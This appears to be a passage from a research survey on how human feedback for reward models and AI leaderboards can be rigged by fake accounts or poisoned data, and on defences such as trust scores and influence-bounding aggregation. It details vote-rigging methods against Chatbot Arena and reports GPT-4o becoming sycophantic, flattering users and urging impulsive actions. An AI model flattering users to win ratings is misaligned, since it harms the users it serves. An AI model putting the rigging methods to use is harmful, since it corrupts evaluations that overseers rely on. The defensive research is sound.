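The researchers ran these tests offline on small models, and neither training method they tried uses a separate reward model. The effect was much weaker with direct preference optimisation than with the other method, at about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers, though the researchers describe it as comparable. Companies may also filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't test. Still, one person could give 200 ratings in a few days without looking unusual.

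### Rigging a public leaderboard

Researchers have studied vote rigging most closely on Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by user votes. Chatbot Arena is not a reward model, but its votes have the same form as the comparisons used to train one, and researchers can use its published records to simulate rigging realistically.

Visitors don't see which models wrote the two answers until they have voted, so an attacker has to work it out. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, found that a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer could identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy if the attacker picked a suitable prompt.

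The researchers then added hostile votes to a simulated leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real ones. Moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and usually fewer than 1,000. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The last of those tested climbed four places with 381 votes.

Each of these votes requires many prompts, because the target model appears in only a small share of pairs. The attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast the 3,127 votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that votes on pairs without the target can also help it, because all the scores come from one fit. For example, the attacker can vote against a rival ranked just above the target, whichever model that rival is paired with.

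They report that a few hundred such votes can improve a model's rank. In a simulation where the attacker always knew which models had answered, 20,000 votes raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places when the attacker voted strategically only on pairs that included the target. In another test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any pair. Similarly, in an earlier example, comparisons with a third answer affected the order of A and B.

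Votes can distort a ranking without any plan behind them. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones, as if from visitors who click without reading, or with votes that always favoured one model. They followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
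|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Of the three models, random votes moved one up five places and another down five, while hostile votes raised all three. Careless and deliberate label changes in a reward model's training data differ in the same way. However, a five-place move may reflect a small change in score, and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes.

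All of these attacks were simulations. Chatbot Arena's developers said in 2025 that they knew of no attempt to rig the real leaderboard.

### Suspected fake reviewers in a working system

Stronger evidence of actual manipulation comes from a different kind of feedback channel. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries of AI agents, which are programs that can act and make payments on someone's behalf. Anyone can rate an agent in these registries to help others decide whether to deal with it. The ratings show what can happen when accounts are nearly free, although they don't compare answers or train a reward model.

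Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Submitting a typical rating cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. The main safeguard stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around it by opening another wallet.

The researchers traced the first funds each reviewer's wallet received and flagged groups of wallets whose funds traced back to the same source. Flagged reviewers supplied 41.4% of ratings on Ethereum, 96.3% on BNB Smart Chain and 92.6% on Base. After their ratings were removed, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had none left.

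Shared funding does not prove that one person controls the wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers may be independent. The test would also miss an attacker who funds each wallet separately. In the largest groups, the ratings also looked automated, with wallets going through long lists of agents and reusing the same scores and labels.

Where enough other ratings remained to recalculate an agent's score, the flagged ratings had raised it by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation instead of each address. The registry would first need a way to identify which addresses belong to the same one.

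### When the users are genuine

User feedback can also make a model worse even without fake accounts. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

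In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. OpenAI also mentioned changes involving memory and newer data, so the ratings were probably one of several causes.

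*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had noticed the model seemed slightly "off". But users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

In its account, OpenAI does not suggest that anyone coordinated the ratings or that a few users dominated them. People may simply rate an agreeable answer highly at the time, even if it is bad for them later. Identity checks and per-person weighting would not have corrected that. OpenAI needed to give the ratings as a whole less weight, or to collect a different kind of evidence about what served users well.

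### What it costs to cast fake votes

Against deliberate rigging, most defences work by making it more expensive. The 2025 leaderboard study by Google and its partners breaks the cost of an attack into three parts:

Cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of identifying the models

N is the number of actions the attack needs, where an action is a prompt or a vote, and m is the number of actions each account may take. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays mainly for the classifier that identifies models, which the researchers estimate at about $440. Someone who wants to change how a chatbot answers wouldn't usually need a classifier, because they can vote based on an answer's content.

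A rate limit reduces m. In the simulation, pushing the first-placed model down to second took 35,000 prompts. If each account cost $1 and could submit 100 prompts in total, the attacker would need 350 accounts and $350. The limit therefore achieves little unless accounts are expensive. It also restricts enthusiastic honest users. One suggestion in the study is to base the limit on the behaviour of ordinary users, for example the median, but that would restrict about half of them.

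Requiring people to log in makes each fake account more expensive. The login can require an email address, a social media profile or a phone number, and phone numbers are usually the hardest to obtain in bulk. Most honest users already have a phone number, so providing one costs them little. But once they are no longer anonymous, they may avoid asking a chatbot about sensitive subjects such as an illness or a political protest, and the developer then loses comparisons on those subjects.

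Bot detection raises an attacker's cost per action. If a site requires a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be difficult for software, attackers can pay a service to solve it, which adds a charge to every vote. Bot detection can also be evaded. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 automated queries on the real Chatbot Arena and got past two commercial bot detectors. They voted only for ties, to avoid helping any model.

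The arena could also reject prompts that somebody has used before. An attacker would then have to train a classifier for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each, so the 35,000 prompts would cost $77,000. This is by far the largest increase in cost, but the rule doesn't work if the target's answers carry a hidden mark that the attacker can read. It also penalises honest visitors for asking common questions. In reward model training data, it would remove repeated judgments of the same prompt, which developers need to measure disagreement.

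By early 2025, Chatbot Arena already had rate limits, bot protection and checks for suspicious users, and was adding logins and another CAPTCHA system. The 2025 leaderboard study *Exploring and Mitigating* acknowledges that no such measure can stop a wealthy attacker who hires many real people to vote.

### Looking for unusual voting patterns

The same study also proposes a test that compares an account's votes with those expected from honest users. A developer simulates many honest accounts and flags the account being tested if fewer than 1% of them have votes at least as unusual.

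This caught attackers who promoted one model and voted randomly on all other pairs, but not those who followed the public ranking on the other pairs. To catch the second group, the researchers added random errors to the published scores so that anyone who copied them could be detected. Larger errors made attackers easier to detect but also made the leaderboard less accurate.

Min and colleagues tested several defences against their own attacks. Suspending accounts that gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from a simple attack. Making about a fifth of the votes normal in the more sophisticated attack lowered the statistical test's detection rate to 20% and reduced the improvement in rank by less than 15%.

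They also tried discarding votes for a model when its opponent was expected to win more than 70% of the time. The more sophisticated attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest version of the filter. The filter also discards honest votes, since even under the Bradley–Terry model the weaker side should win some of these contests.

The example with 41 annotators shows why bias is hard to detect in an account with few votes. Suppose the developer knows from trusted data that ordinary people choose A 40% of the time, and flags any account that chooses A more often than chance would produce in 1% of cases. The probability of five votes out of five for A is 0.4⁵, or 1.02%, so an account with that record passes. The prolific annotator can therefore cast five votes from each of 60 accounts without being flagged. Under per-person weighting, this gives A 70%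 of the total.

The test flags any account that chooses A in at least nine of ten comparisons, so an honest person who prefers A 90% of the time has a 74% chance of being flagged. An attacker, unlike an honest person, knows to avoid the test by making only a few comparisons from each account.

Comparing annotators with each other is even less reliable on questions of taste. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on five criteria, with no time limit. Their agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes below 0. Since careful people disagree this much, we can't use disagreement to identify careless annotators. An attacker can also hide by submitting mainly open-ended prompts. Zhao and colleagues think comparing people's overall rankings of models would work better,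 because those tend to agree more than individual votes do. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choices.

### Proof of personhood and protecting the status quo

A proof of personhood is a credential that each person can get only once. An organisation might issue it after checking an identity document, scanning an iris or meeting the applicant. If everyone on a site had exactly one, the prolific annotator would again have a single account, and per-person weighting would again give 41.2%.

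Identity verification is the most direct answer to a Sybil attack, but some people will sell or lend their credentials. Verification also doesn't reveal why someone votes as they do, so a company could tell 300 employees what to choose and they would all pass every check. Collecting documents or biometric data adds to the privacy risks of storing annotator identifiers.

Voting theorists have studied ways to limit the influence of fake voters without identifying them. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule that adds imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose a group has three honest members, who all oppose a change, and two fake ones, who vote for it. If two of the honest members don't vote, the change passes by two votes to one. With two imaginary votes added for the status quo, it fails by three to two.

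But it also makes real change harder. Suppose every honest voter wants a change that the fake accounts oppose, but only one honest voter votes. That person now faces four opposing votes instead of two. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule offers a better trade-off between these two risks if any honest voter might abstain.

A developer could apply the idea by keeping the existing reward model's preference unless new feedback beats it by a set margin. This is reasonable when there are few fake accounts. In the example, however, the 300 one-vote accounts and the forty ordinary annotators together cast 286 votes for A and 54 for B. Keeping B ahead would require a margin of more than 232 votes. That is over five times the number of real annotators, so they could not change the result even if they all agreed.

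### Trust and vouching in Solidago

A site can give accounts different amounts of trust, which is a middle option between strict identity checks and none. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a public website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. At the time of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons. The system turns these comparisons into scores for videos, much as a reward model scores a chatbot's answers.

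Pretrusted users have confirmed an email address at an organisation where one person can't easily obtain many. An address at the World Health Organization qualifies, but one from Proton Mail doesn't, because anyone can open several. These users start with a trust of 1, and everyone else starts with 0.

Users can then vouch for each other. Someone's trust is

Trust(v) = min(1, pretrust(v) + β × Σ Trust(u) / (5 + number of people u vouches for))

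where the sum runs over everyone who vouches for v, and β is 0.8 on Tournesol. Trust depends on other people's trust, so the program repeats the calculation until the values settle. The formula limits abuse in three ways.

The 5 stands for five imaginary people whom every user also vouches for. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them 0.8 × 1/6, or 0.13. If the user vouches for five people, each gets 0.08, and the total rises from 0.13 to 0.40. Without the 5, the total would stay the same and each new vouch would take trust away from earlier ones, which would discourage people from vouching. The total a user passes on directly is always less than 0.8, however many people they vouch for.

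The minimum caps trust at 1, so a celebrity with hundreds of supporters has no more trust than a pretrusted user with none. The cap applies during the calculation as well as at the end, so popular people can't pass the excess on to others.

The factor β makes trust fade as it passes from one person to the next. Suppose a pretrusted user secretly controls many fake accounts. The user can pass them at most 0.8 in total, which they can use to vouch for more fake accounts. Those receive at most 0.8², or 0.64, and so on. The most that all the accounts can gain is

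0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = β / (1 − β) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Hoang and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of vouching, including loops, removing one user's vouches changes the total trust across all users by no more than β / (1 − β) times the trust that user would have without those vouches. If the pretrusted user vouches for 100 fake accounts that all vouch for each other, the accounts' trust totals 3.2, or about 0.03 each. With 1,000 accounts, the total is 3.9. Under per-person weighting, the same accounts would have 100 and 1,000 votes.

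The bound applies to each dishonest user separately, so ten pretrusted users who cooperate could give their fake accounts a total trust of up to 40. A lower β would reduce this, but it would also reduce the trust that honest newcomers get from the people who vouch for them. With β at 0.5, the bound falls from 4 to 1, and a single vouch is worth at most 0.08 instead of 0.13.

### Voting rights for untrusted users

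Tournesol's users wanted people without any trust to have some say too. Solidago therefore adds a second step, which decides how much each person's opinion counts on each video. Everyone who rated the video receives at least a minimum voting right, and anyone with more trust than this keeps the higher figure. The program sets the minimum, never above 1, so that the extra votes handed out in this way add up to no more than

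2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the people who rated the video)

Suppose 20 fully trusted users and 100 untrusted accounts rate the same video. The untrusted accounts' combined weight is limited to 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 4 votes, so each gets 0.04 of a vote. The trusted users have 20 votes in total. If an attacker opens another 900 accounts, each untrusted account gets 0.004 of a vote and their total is still 4. With only three untrusted accounts, each would get a full vote, because three is below the limit.

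The protection is much weaker when few trusted people have rated a video:

| Fully trusted raters | Votes for a large group of untrusted accounts | Their share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 100 | 12.0 | 11% |

When a video has only one or two trusted users, fake accounts can outvote them. Solidago limits the damage later, when it combines opinions into a score. The same weakness would be serious in a reward model, because most pairs of answers have only one or two judgments. A developer would probably have to calculate voting rights across a whole subject instead of a single pair.

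In the example with 41 annotators, these rules work well if the developer trusts the right people. Suppose the forty ordinary annotators are fully trusted and the prolific annotator uses 300 untrusted accounts. Those accounts share 6 votes, and a simple weighted average gives A 46.5%, so B stays ahead. But if only five of the forty are trusted, the other 35 share 2.5 votes with the 300 fake accounts, and A gets 54.9%. B stays ahead only if at least 12 of the forty are fully trusted.

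Hoang and colleagues ran Solidago on Tournesol and also tested it on simulated users. In the simulation, every pretrusted user was honest, and dishonest users vouched only for each other. It therefore didn't test what happens when a pretrusted user joins the attack, although the theorem shows that the damage in that case is limited.

### Who gets left out

Hoang and colleagues call a system that admits only pretrusted users "very exclusive". On Tournesol, an employee of a recognised institution gets full trust by confirming an email address. A retired person or a self-employed builder with a free email account would need about eight pretrusted users to vouch for them if those users vouched for nobody else, or 13 if each vouched for five people.

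People also tend to vouch for those they know, who often resemble them. If the first trusted users are mostly academics, trust will spread to their colleagues and friends before it reaches anyone else. The bound of 4 applies equally to a group of fake accounts and a real community whose only link to the trusted users is one member. In both cases, everyone who depends on that member's vouches shares the same small amount of trust.

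Other checks also leave people out. Phone requirements exclude people without their own number, and document checks exclude people without identity documents. CAPTCHAs can be difficult for people with poor eyesight. Limits per network address count everyone in a household, library or university as one person. Solidago lets people keep their ratings private, which protects anyone who might face retaliation, but private ratings count half as much as public ones because outsiders can't check them.

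These exclusions bias the result if they are correlated with preferences. Suppose half of a site's honest users can pass an identity check, and 40% of them prefer A, compared with 60% of those who can't pass. Overall, 50% of honest users prefer A, but the developer measures 40%. Without the check, an attacker whose accounts always voted for A would need 20% of all accounts to cause an error of the same size. If the developer expects a smaller share of fakes than that, the check adds more error than it prevents.

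A developer can look for this bias by keeping the unverified votes and comparing them with the verified ones on the same kinds of answer. If the two groups agree, it matters little which one the reward model is trained on. If they disagree, the unverified group may contain fake accounts, or real people whom the check excluded. To get some idea which, the developer could invite a random sample of the unverified users to verify their identity, with help and payment for those who find it difficult.

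## Aggregation rules that bound each person's influence

Per-person loss weights and trust scores change how much each judgment counts, but the developer still fits one model to the pooled data. The developer can instead estimate each person's preferences separately, then combine the estimates with a rule that limits how far any one person can move the result. Extra comparisons from one person then make that person's estimate more precise without giving them more influence.

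In the example with 41 annotators, each person's choices between A and B translate into a reward gap of +2.20 for the prolific annotator and −0.41 for each of the other forty. The average gap is −0.34 and the median is −0.41. B wins by either measure, and would still win if the prolific annotator had supplied 30,000 comparisons instead of 300.

An extreme opinion can still sway the average, though. One person with a gap above about 16 would put A ahead, and someone who always chooses A has an infinite gap under the Bradley–Terry model. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that person is, but it has other problems when few people have judged an answer.

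### A limit on what one person can change

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, define a property called Lipschitz resilience. A rule has it, with limit L, if removing any one person's scores changes the final score of each item by no more than L:

|score of item a with everyone − score of item a without person n| ≤ L

This must hold for every item and every person, whatever the others submit. F dishonest people can therefore move an item's score by at most F × L, even if they are a majority of those who rated it. One person can change the gap between two items' scores by at most 2L, by raising one score and lowering the other.

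The ordinary average doesn't have this property. If one honest person gives an item 0 and a newcomer gives it 1,000, the average jumps to 500. Restricting scores to between −10 and 10 helps, but the newcomer can still move the average by 5. If 99 honest people had given the item 0, the newcomer could move it by only 0.1, but most pairs of answers in a preference dataset have only one or two judgments.

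The median also fails to bound each person's influence. If only one person has rated an item, the median is that person's rating. Even with many raters, one person can decide the median if the others are evenly divided. When 50 people give an item 0 and 50 give it 10, one more person can make the median either 0 or 10.

### The regularised median

Allouah and colleagues fix this with a quadratically regularised median. For scores θ_n, it is the value z that minimises

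z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|

where the sum runs over everyone who rated the item. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards 0, and the pull gets stronger as z moves away. Each person pulls towards their own score with a constant strength of 1, however far away it is.

Suppose a lone rater gives an item a score of 10, and L is less than 10. For z between 0 and 10, the expression is z² / (2L) + 10 − z, and its derivative is z/L − 1. The derivative is zero at z = L, so the rater moves the item from 0 to L. A score of 1,000 would have the same effect. If three people give the item a score of 10, the derivative becomes z/L − 3, and the item moves to 3L, or to 10 if 3L is larger.

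More generally, z/L equals the number of people who scored the item above z minus the number who scored it below, unless z lands exactly on somebody's score. With L = 1, this gives:

| Scores | Ordinary median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| One 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three 10s | 10 | 3 |
| Ten 10s | 10 | 10 |
| Five 8s | 8 | 5 |
| Five 8s and one −10 | 8 | 4 |
| Fifty 0s and fifty-one 10s | 10 | 1 |

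The protection also affects honest raters. Five people who agree that an item deserves 8 can raise its score only to 5, because the rule limits them just as it would limit five attackers. A smaller L makes this worse. With L = 0.1, it would take 100 people to bring an item up to 10. In the example with 41 annotators, 40 agree closely, so any L above about 0.01 leaves the result at −0.41.

Like the ordinary median, the regularised median mostly ignores how strongly people feel. Allouah and colleagues also offer a version of the average that keeps this information when enough people take part. It first computes a regularised median with a limit of L/4. If m people rated the item, the rule then moves any score more than L × m / 4 away from this median to exactly that distance, and averages the results.

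The range can widen as more people join because each person's share of the average shrinks at the same rate. A single score can therefore directly shift the average by at most L/2, and the rest of the allowance covers that person's effect on the range itself. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and L = 1, the result is the ordinary average once 80 people have rated the item.

The limit applies per account, so someone with 300 accounts could still move a score by up to 300L. Allouah and colleagues extend the guarantee to fractional votes, which makes it easy to combine with trust scores. If an attacker's fake accounts have a total weight of 4, they can move a score by at most 4L, however many there are.

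### Putting people's scores on one scale

Before combining scores, a developer has to make them comparable. One person may rate everything between 6 and 8 while another uses the whole range. Reward models fitted to each person's comparisons have the same problem. Comparisons don't fix a zero point, and someone who chooses very consistently gets larger gaps between scores than someone who makes mistakes.

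Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, the obvious solution, fails when people have rated different items. An example in the paper has four items with true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One group of people scores only the first three, as −3, −2 and 0. The other scores only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6. Both groups agree with the true values apart from scale. After rescaling, the first group's scores are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second's are 0, 2/3 and 1. The third item therefore gets 1 from the first group and 2/3 from the second, because the first group didn't rate the fourth item.

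Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, corrects this in four steps:

1. It rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It compares each person with everyone who scored at least two of the same items differently, and estimates how much to stretch or shrink that person's scores.
3. It uses the items people have in common to estimate how far to shift each person's scores up or down.
4. It combines the adjusted scores for each item with the regularised median.

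In the example, both groups put the second and third items 2/3 apart after rescaling, so neither group's scores need stretching. Raising the second group's scores by 1/3 relative to the first's gives 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, which has the right spacing.

An attacker could try to corrupt the adjustments instead of the final vote by submitting scores that make honest people's scales look wrong. The second and third steps therefore use the protected average described above. Mehestan gives each protected calculation a limit of L/7, which keeps any one person's total effect within L.

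Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers the true scores when everyone agrees apart from scale, any two people have enough items in common, and enough people have scored each item. By their formula, 128/L people per item are enough in the four-item example, or 1,280 when L = 0.1, though fewer may also work. They also conjecture that no rule with Lipschitz resilience can always recover the preferences of a mere majority.

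Simulations with 150 voters and 300 items tested the Mehestan algorithm against simpler methods, measuring how well each method's final scores correlated with the true ones. Half the voters didn't rate the best fifth of items, and the other half didn't rate the worst fifth. The plain median did badly throughout. Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters had rated enough items, whereas rescaling followed by a median did not. When ratings were very sparse, rescaling followed by a median did better than Mehestan, because voters had too few rated items in common.

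Setting L to 0.1 made Mehestan slightly less accurate when everyone was honest, but much more accurate when some voters were malicious. Without a limit, attackers could disrupt the common scale. But every honest voter in these simulations had the same underlying preferences, so the results provide little evidence about how the algorithm handles real disagreement.

### Removing the incentive to exaggerate

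People who know how a developer combines their preferences may misreport those preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two features of an answer, such as brevity and warmth. The first person values only brevity and the second only warmth. One style of answer scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

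A developer who adds up the two people's satisfaction picks the first style, by 1 to 0.75. If the first person instead claims to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75. The developer then picks the second style, and the first person's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with one existing method, a single person who misreports preferences this way can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

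A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Requiring this strictly can greatly reduce annotators' total satisfaction. A voting theory theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction in the worst case, or 5% with 20 annotators.

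They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model separately for each person, using maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), to estimate the weight that person puts on each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case score, given the margins of error.

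The median removes much of the incentive to exaggerate. If a third person in the example has a weight of 0.5 on warmth, the median weight is 0.5 whether the first person reports 0 or −1.

The guarantee needs strong assumptions. Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the chatbot must be able to adjust each feature independently of the others. If the weights are also known exactly, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, because the best policy raises or lowers a feature according to the sign of its median weight. Real features are often linked. For example, an answer that gives more evidence is usually longer.

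Under these assumptions, and leaving out logarithmic terms, the most a person can gain by misreporting is

Gain ≤ constant × κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is how many comparisons each person made, and κ is small if those comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours well. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

There is also a cost in welfare, meaning people's average satisfaction. Compared with the best possible policy, the loss is at most

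Loss ≤ constant × √(d / k) + constant × κ* × k × √(d / n)

where κ* measures how well the data covers the best policy. Recruiting more people reduces the first term but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of people, each of them must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which means eight times as many in total. The constants are unspecified, so the formula can't tell a real project how much data it needs.

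The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average weight as more people join, which may not happen when a minority feels strongly. Suppose 20% of the college applicants have a weight of +10 on hearing about the Pell Grant and the other 80% have −1. The average is +1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm overall, but the median is −1. A rule that stops people from exaggerating their interests can therefore also stop them from expressing strong interests they really have.

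Ordinary RLHF may be less open to this kind of manipulation than the 2025 paper suggests, depending on how people can misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies the extreme case in which annotators always choose the answer they report preferring, so they can misstate which answer they prefer but not how strongly. In the paper's model, RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue separately. Annotators have more opportunity to manipulate the result when they can also adjust how often they pick each answer, for example by choosing A 95% of the time instead of 70%.

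### A jury of individual reward models

Fitting a separate reward model for each person normally takes far more comparisons than most people make. Low-rank reward modelling needs fewer because it assumes that people's preferences differ in only a few ways. It learns a small set of shared scoring functions and represents each person by a set of weights on them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights.

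Freedman proposes using these individual models as a jury. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Because the jurors submit rankings instead of scores, multiplying all of a person's weights by ten does not change the result. Each juror has one ballot, so in the example with 41 annotators B would beat A by 40 votes to 1.

A single ballot can still decide a close election, so this approach doesn't have Lipschitz resilience. Prolific annotators also keep some indirect influence, because the method learns the shared scoring functions from everyone's comparisons and weights every comparison equally. The people who judge most therefore help determine which differences between answers the jury can express. Per-person loss weights could reduce that effect.

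To test the idea, Freedman simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with different weights on six moral concerns such as equality, loyalty and purity. The models estimated from 20 comparisons per person matched that person's true preferences on 86% to 91% of answer pairs. Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

Freedman compared four voting rules, including the Borda count that standard RLHF follows. The four rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from the same century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed the three centuries. On gender equality, two rules picked one answer and two picked another. Giving everyone one vote therefore doesn't settle the outcome when people disagree, because the developer still has to choose how to count the votes.

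This was a small demonstration. Freedman specified the annotators' values and each answer's features by hand, so it didn't test whether the method can learn useful scoring functions from real text.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Limiting each person's influence doesn't limit the influence of a group that thinks alike. Of WebGPT's 56 contractors, 46 came through one vendor, so if those 46 shared a habit, the median contractor would share it too. Bridging algorithms deal with this by giving more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree.

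The best-known example decides which notes X shows to the public in Community Notes. It predicts each rating, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", as

Rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The note's own score, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for these. X publishes a note only if i_n is above 0.4. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that f_n must also be between −0.5 and 0.5.

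Suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 call a note helpful, and ten at −1 call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings perfectly with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.33, so X doesn't publish the note, although 90% of raters found it helpful. Another thousand supporters at +1 would leave i_n unchanged. If both sides found the note helpful, i_n would be 0.83.

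When only one side has rated a note, a good note and a partisan one can produce the same ratings. The algorithm favors the partisan explanation because it penalizes the note's own score, i_n, five times as heavily as the note's viewpoint. If everyone at viewpoint +1 called a note helpful and nobody at −1 had rated it, i_n would be about 0.14.

This calculation ignores the penalties when both sides have voted, and it takes the raters' viewpoints as given. In practice, the algorithm learns the viewpoints from the same ratings. It can only find divisions that appear in those ratings, so it wouldn't correct a habit that every annotator shares. With one dimension, it may also miss a group that differs from the others in a way unrelated to the main divide.

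### Training language models on community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using these ratings to train language models to write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft. The reward would be the note's expected bridging score, i_n, calculated from those predictions. Human raters would still decide which notes to publish.

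Extra comparisons from a large group would raise a bridging reward much less than an ordinary one, because the viewpoint term would account for most of the group's support.

Li and colleagues discuss the proposal's risks. A model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes if raters can't spot the errors. It might also settle on bland wording that nobody objects to. Agreement across groups is a poor target for factual questions on which one group is mistaken, because that group may dislike the correct answer.

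X has since put parts of this into practice. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that the community guides partly through model training. This writer is the closest example of feedback from a bridging system influencing a deployed language model. But the paper compares it with all other AI writers as a group and doesn't control for differences in operating cost or how many posts they saw, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

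### Suppressing notes by voting together

A rule that requires support from both sides also makes it easier for a minority to block something. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as real ratings are. Coordinated raters rated notes honestly, except for helpful notes with a particular viewpoint, which they marked down.

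When these raters reached about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted. Notes with the opposite viewpoint were almost unaffected. The publication rate for all targeted notes, helpful or not, fell from around 20% to around 1%.

Suppressing notes took fewer attackers when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate based on viewpoint. Depending on the combination of these conditions, 5% to 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. A drop in the publication of notes from one viewpoint could be a warning sign, but the algorithm's estimates of notes' viewpoints also became less accurate during an attack.

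The algorithm filters out people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In a related simulation, where the bad raters marked down all helpful notes, this worked until these raters made up about 12% of the total. Beyond that, they had changed the outcomes so much that their own ratings looked accurate. Reliability scores based on agreement have the same weakness.

Even with no attackers, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the baseline simulations. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. The simulated notes also differed between the two tests, but sparse ratings probably explain much of the gap.

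These results depend on assumptions about how people rate. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used historical data from X and found that coordinated accounts could also fake agreement between viewpoints. They studied only the core algorithm, without X's additional safeguards, and say that X has since introduced measures against the problem.

### When fake participants approach a majority

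Many robust rules rely on most contributors being honest. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated what happens as honest contributors lose their majority. Ten honest hospitals used federated learning, each sending updates to a shared model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. Fake hospitals then joined and trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

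The table gives the probability that the finished model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and without an attack the model scored between about 0.87 and 0.89.

| Rule for combining updates | 5 fakes (33%) | 10 fakes (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.25 |
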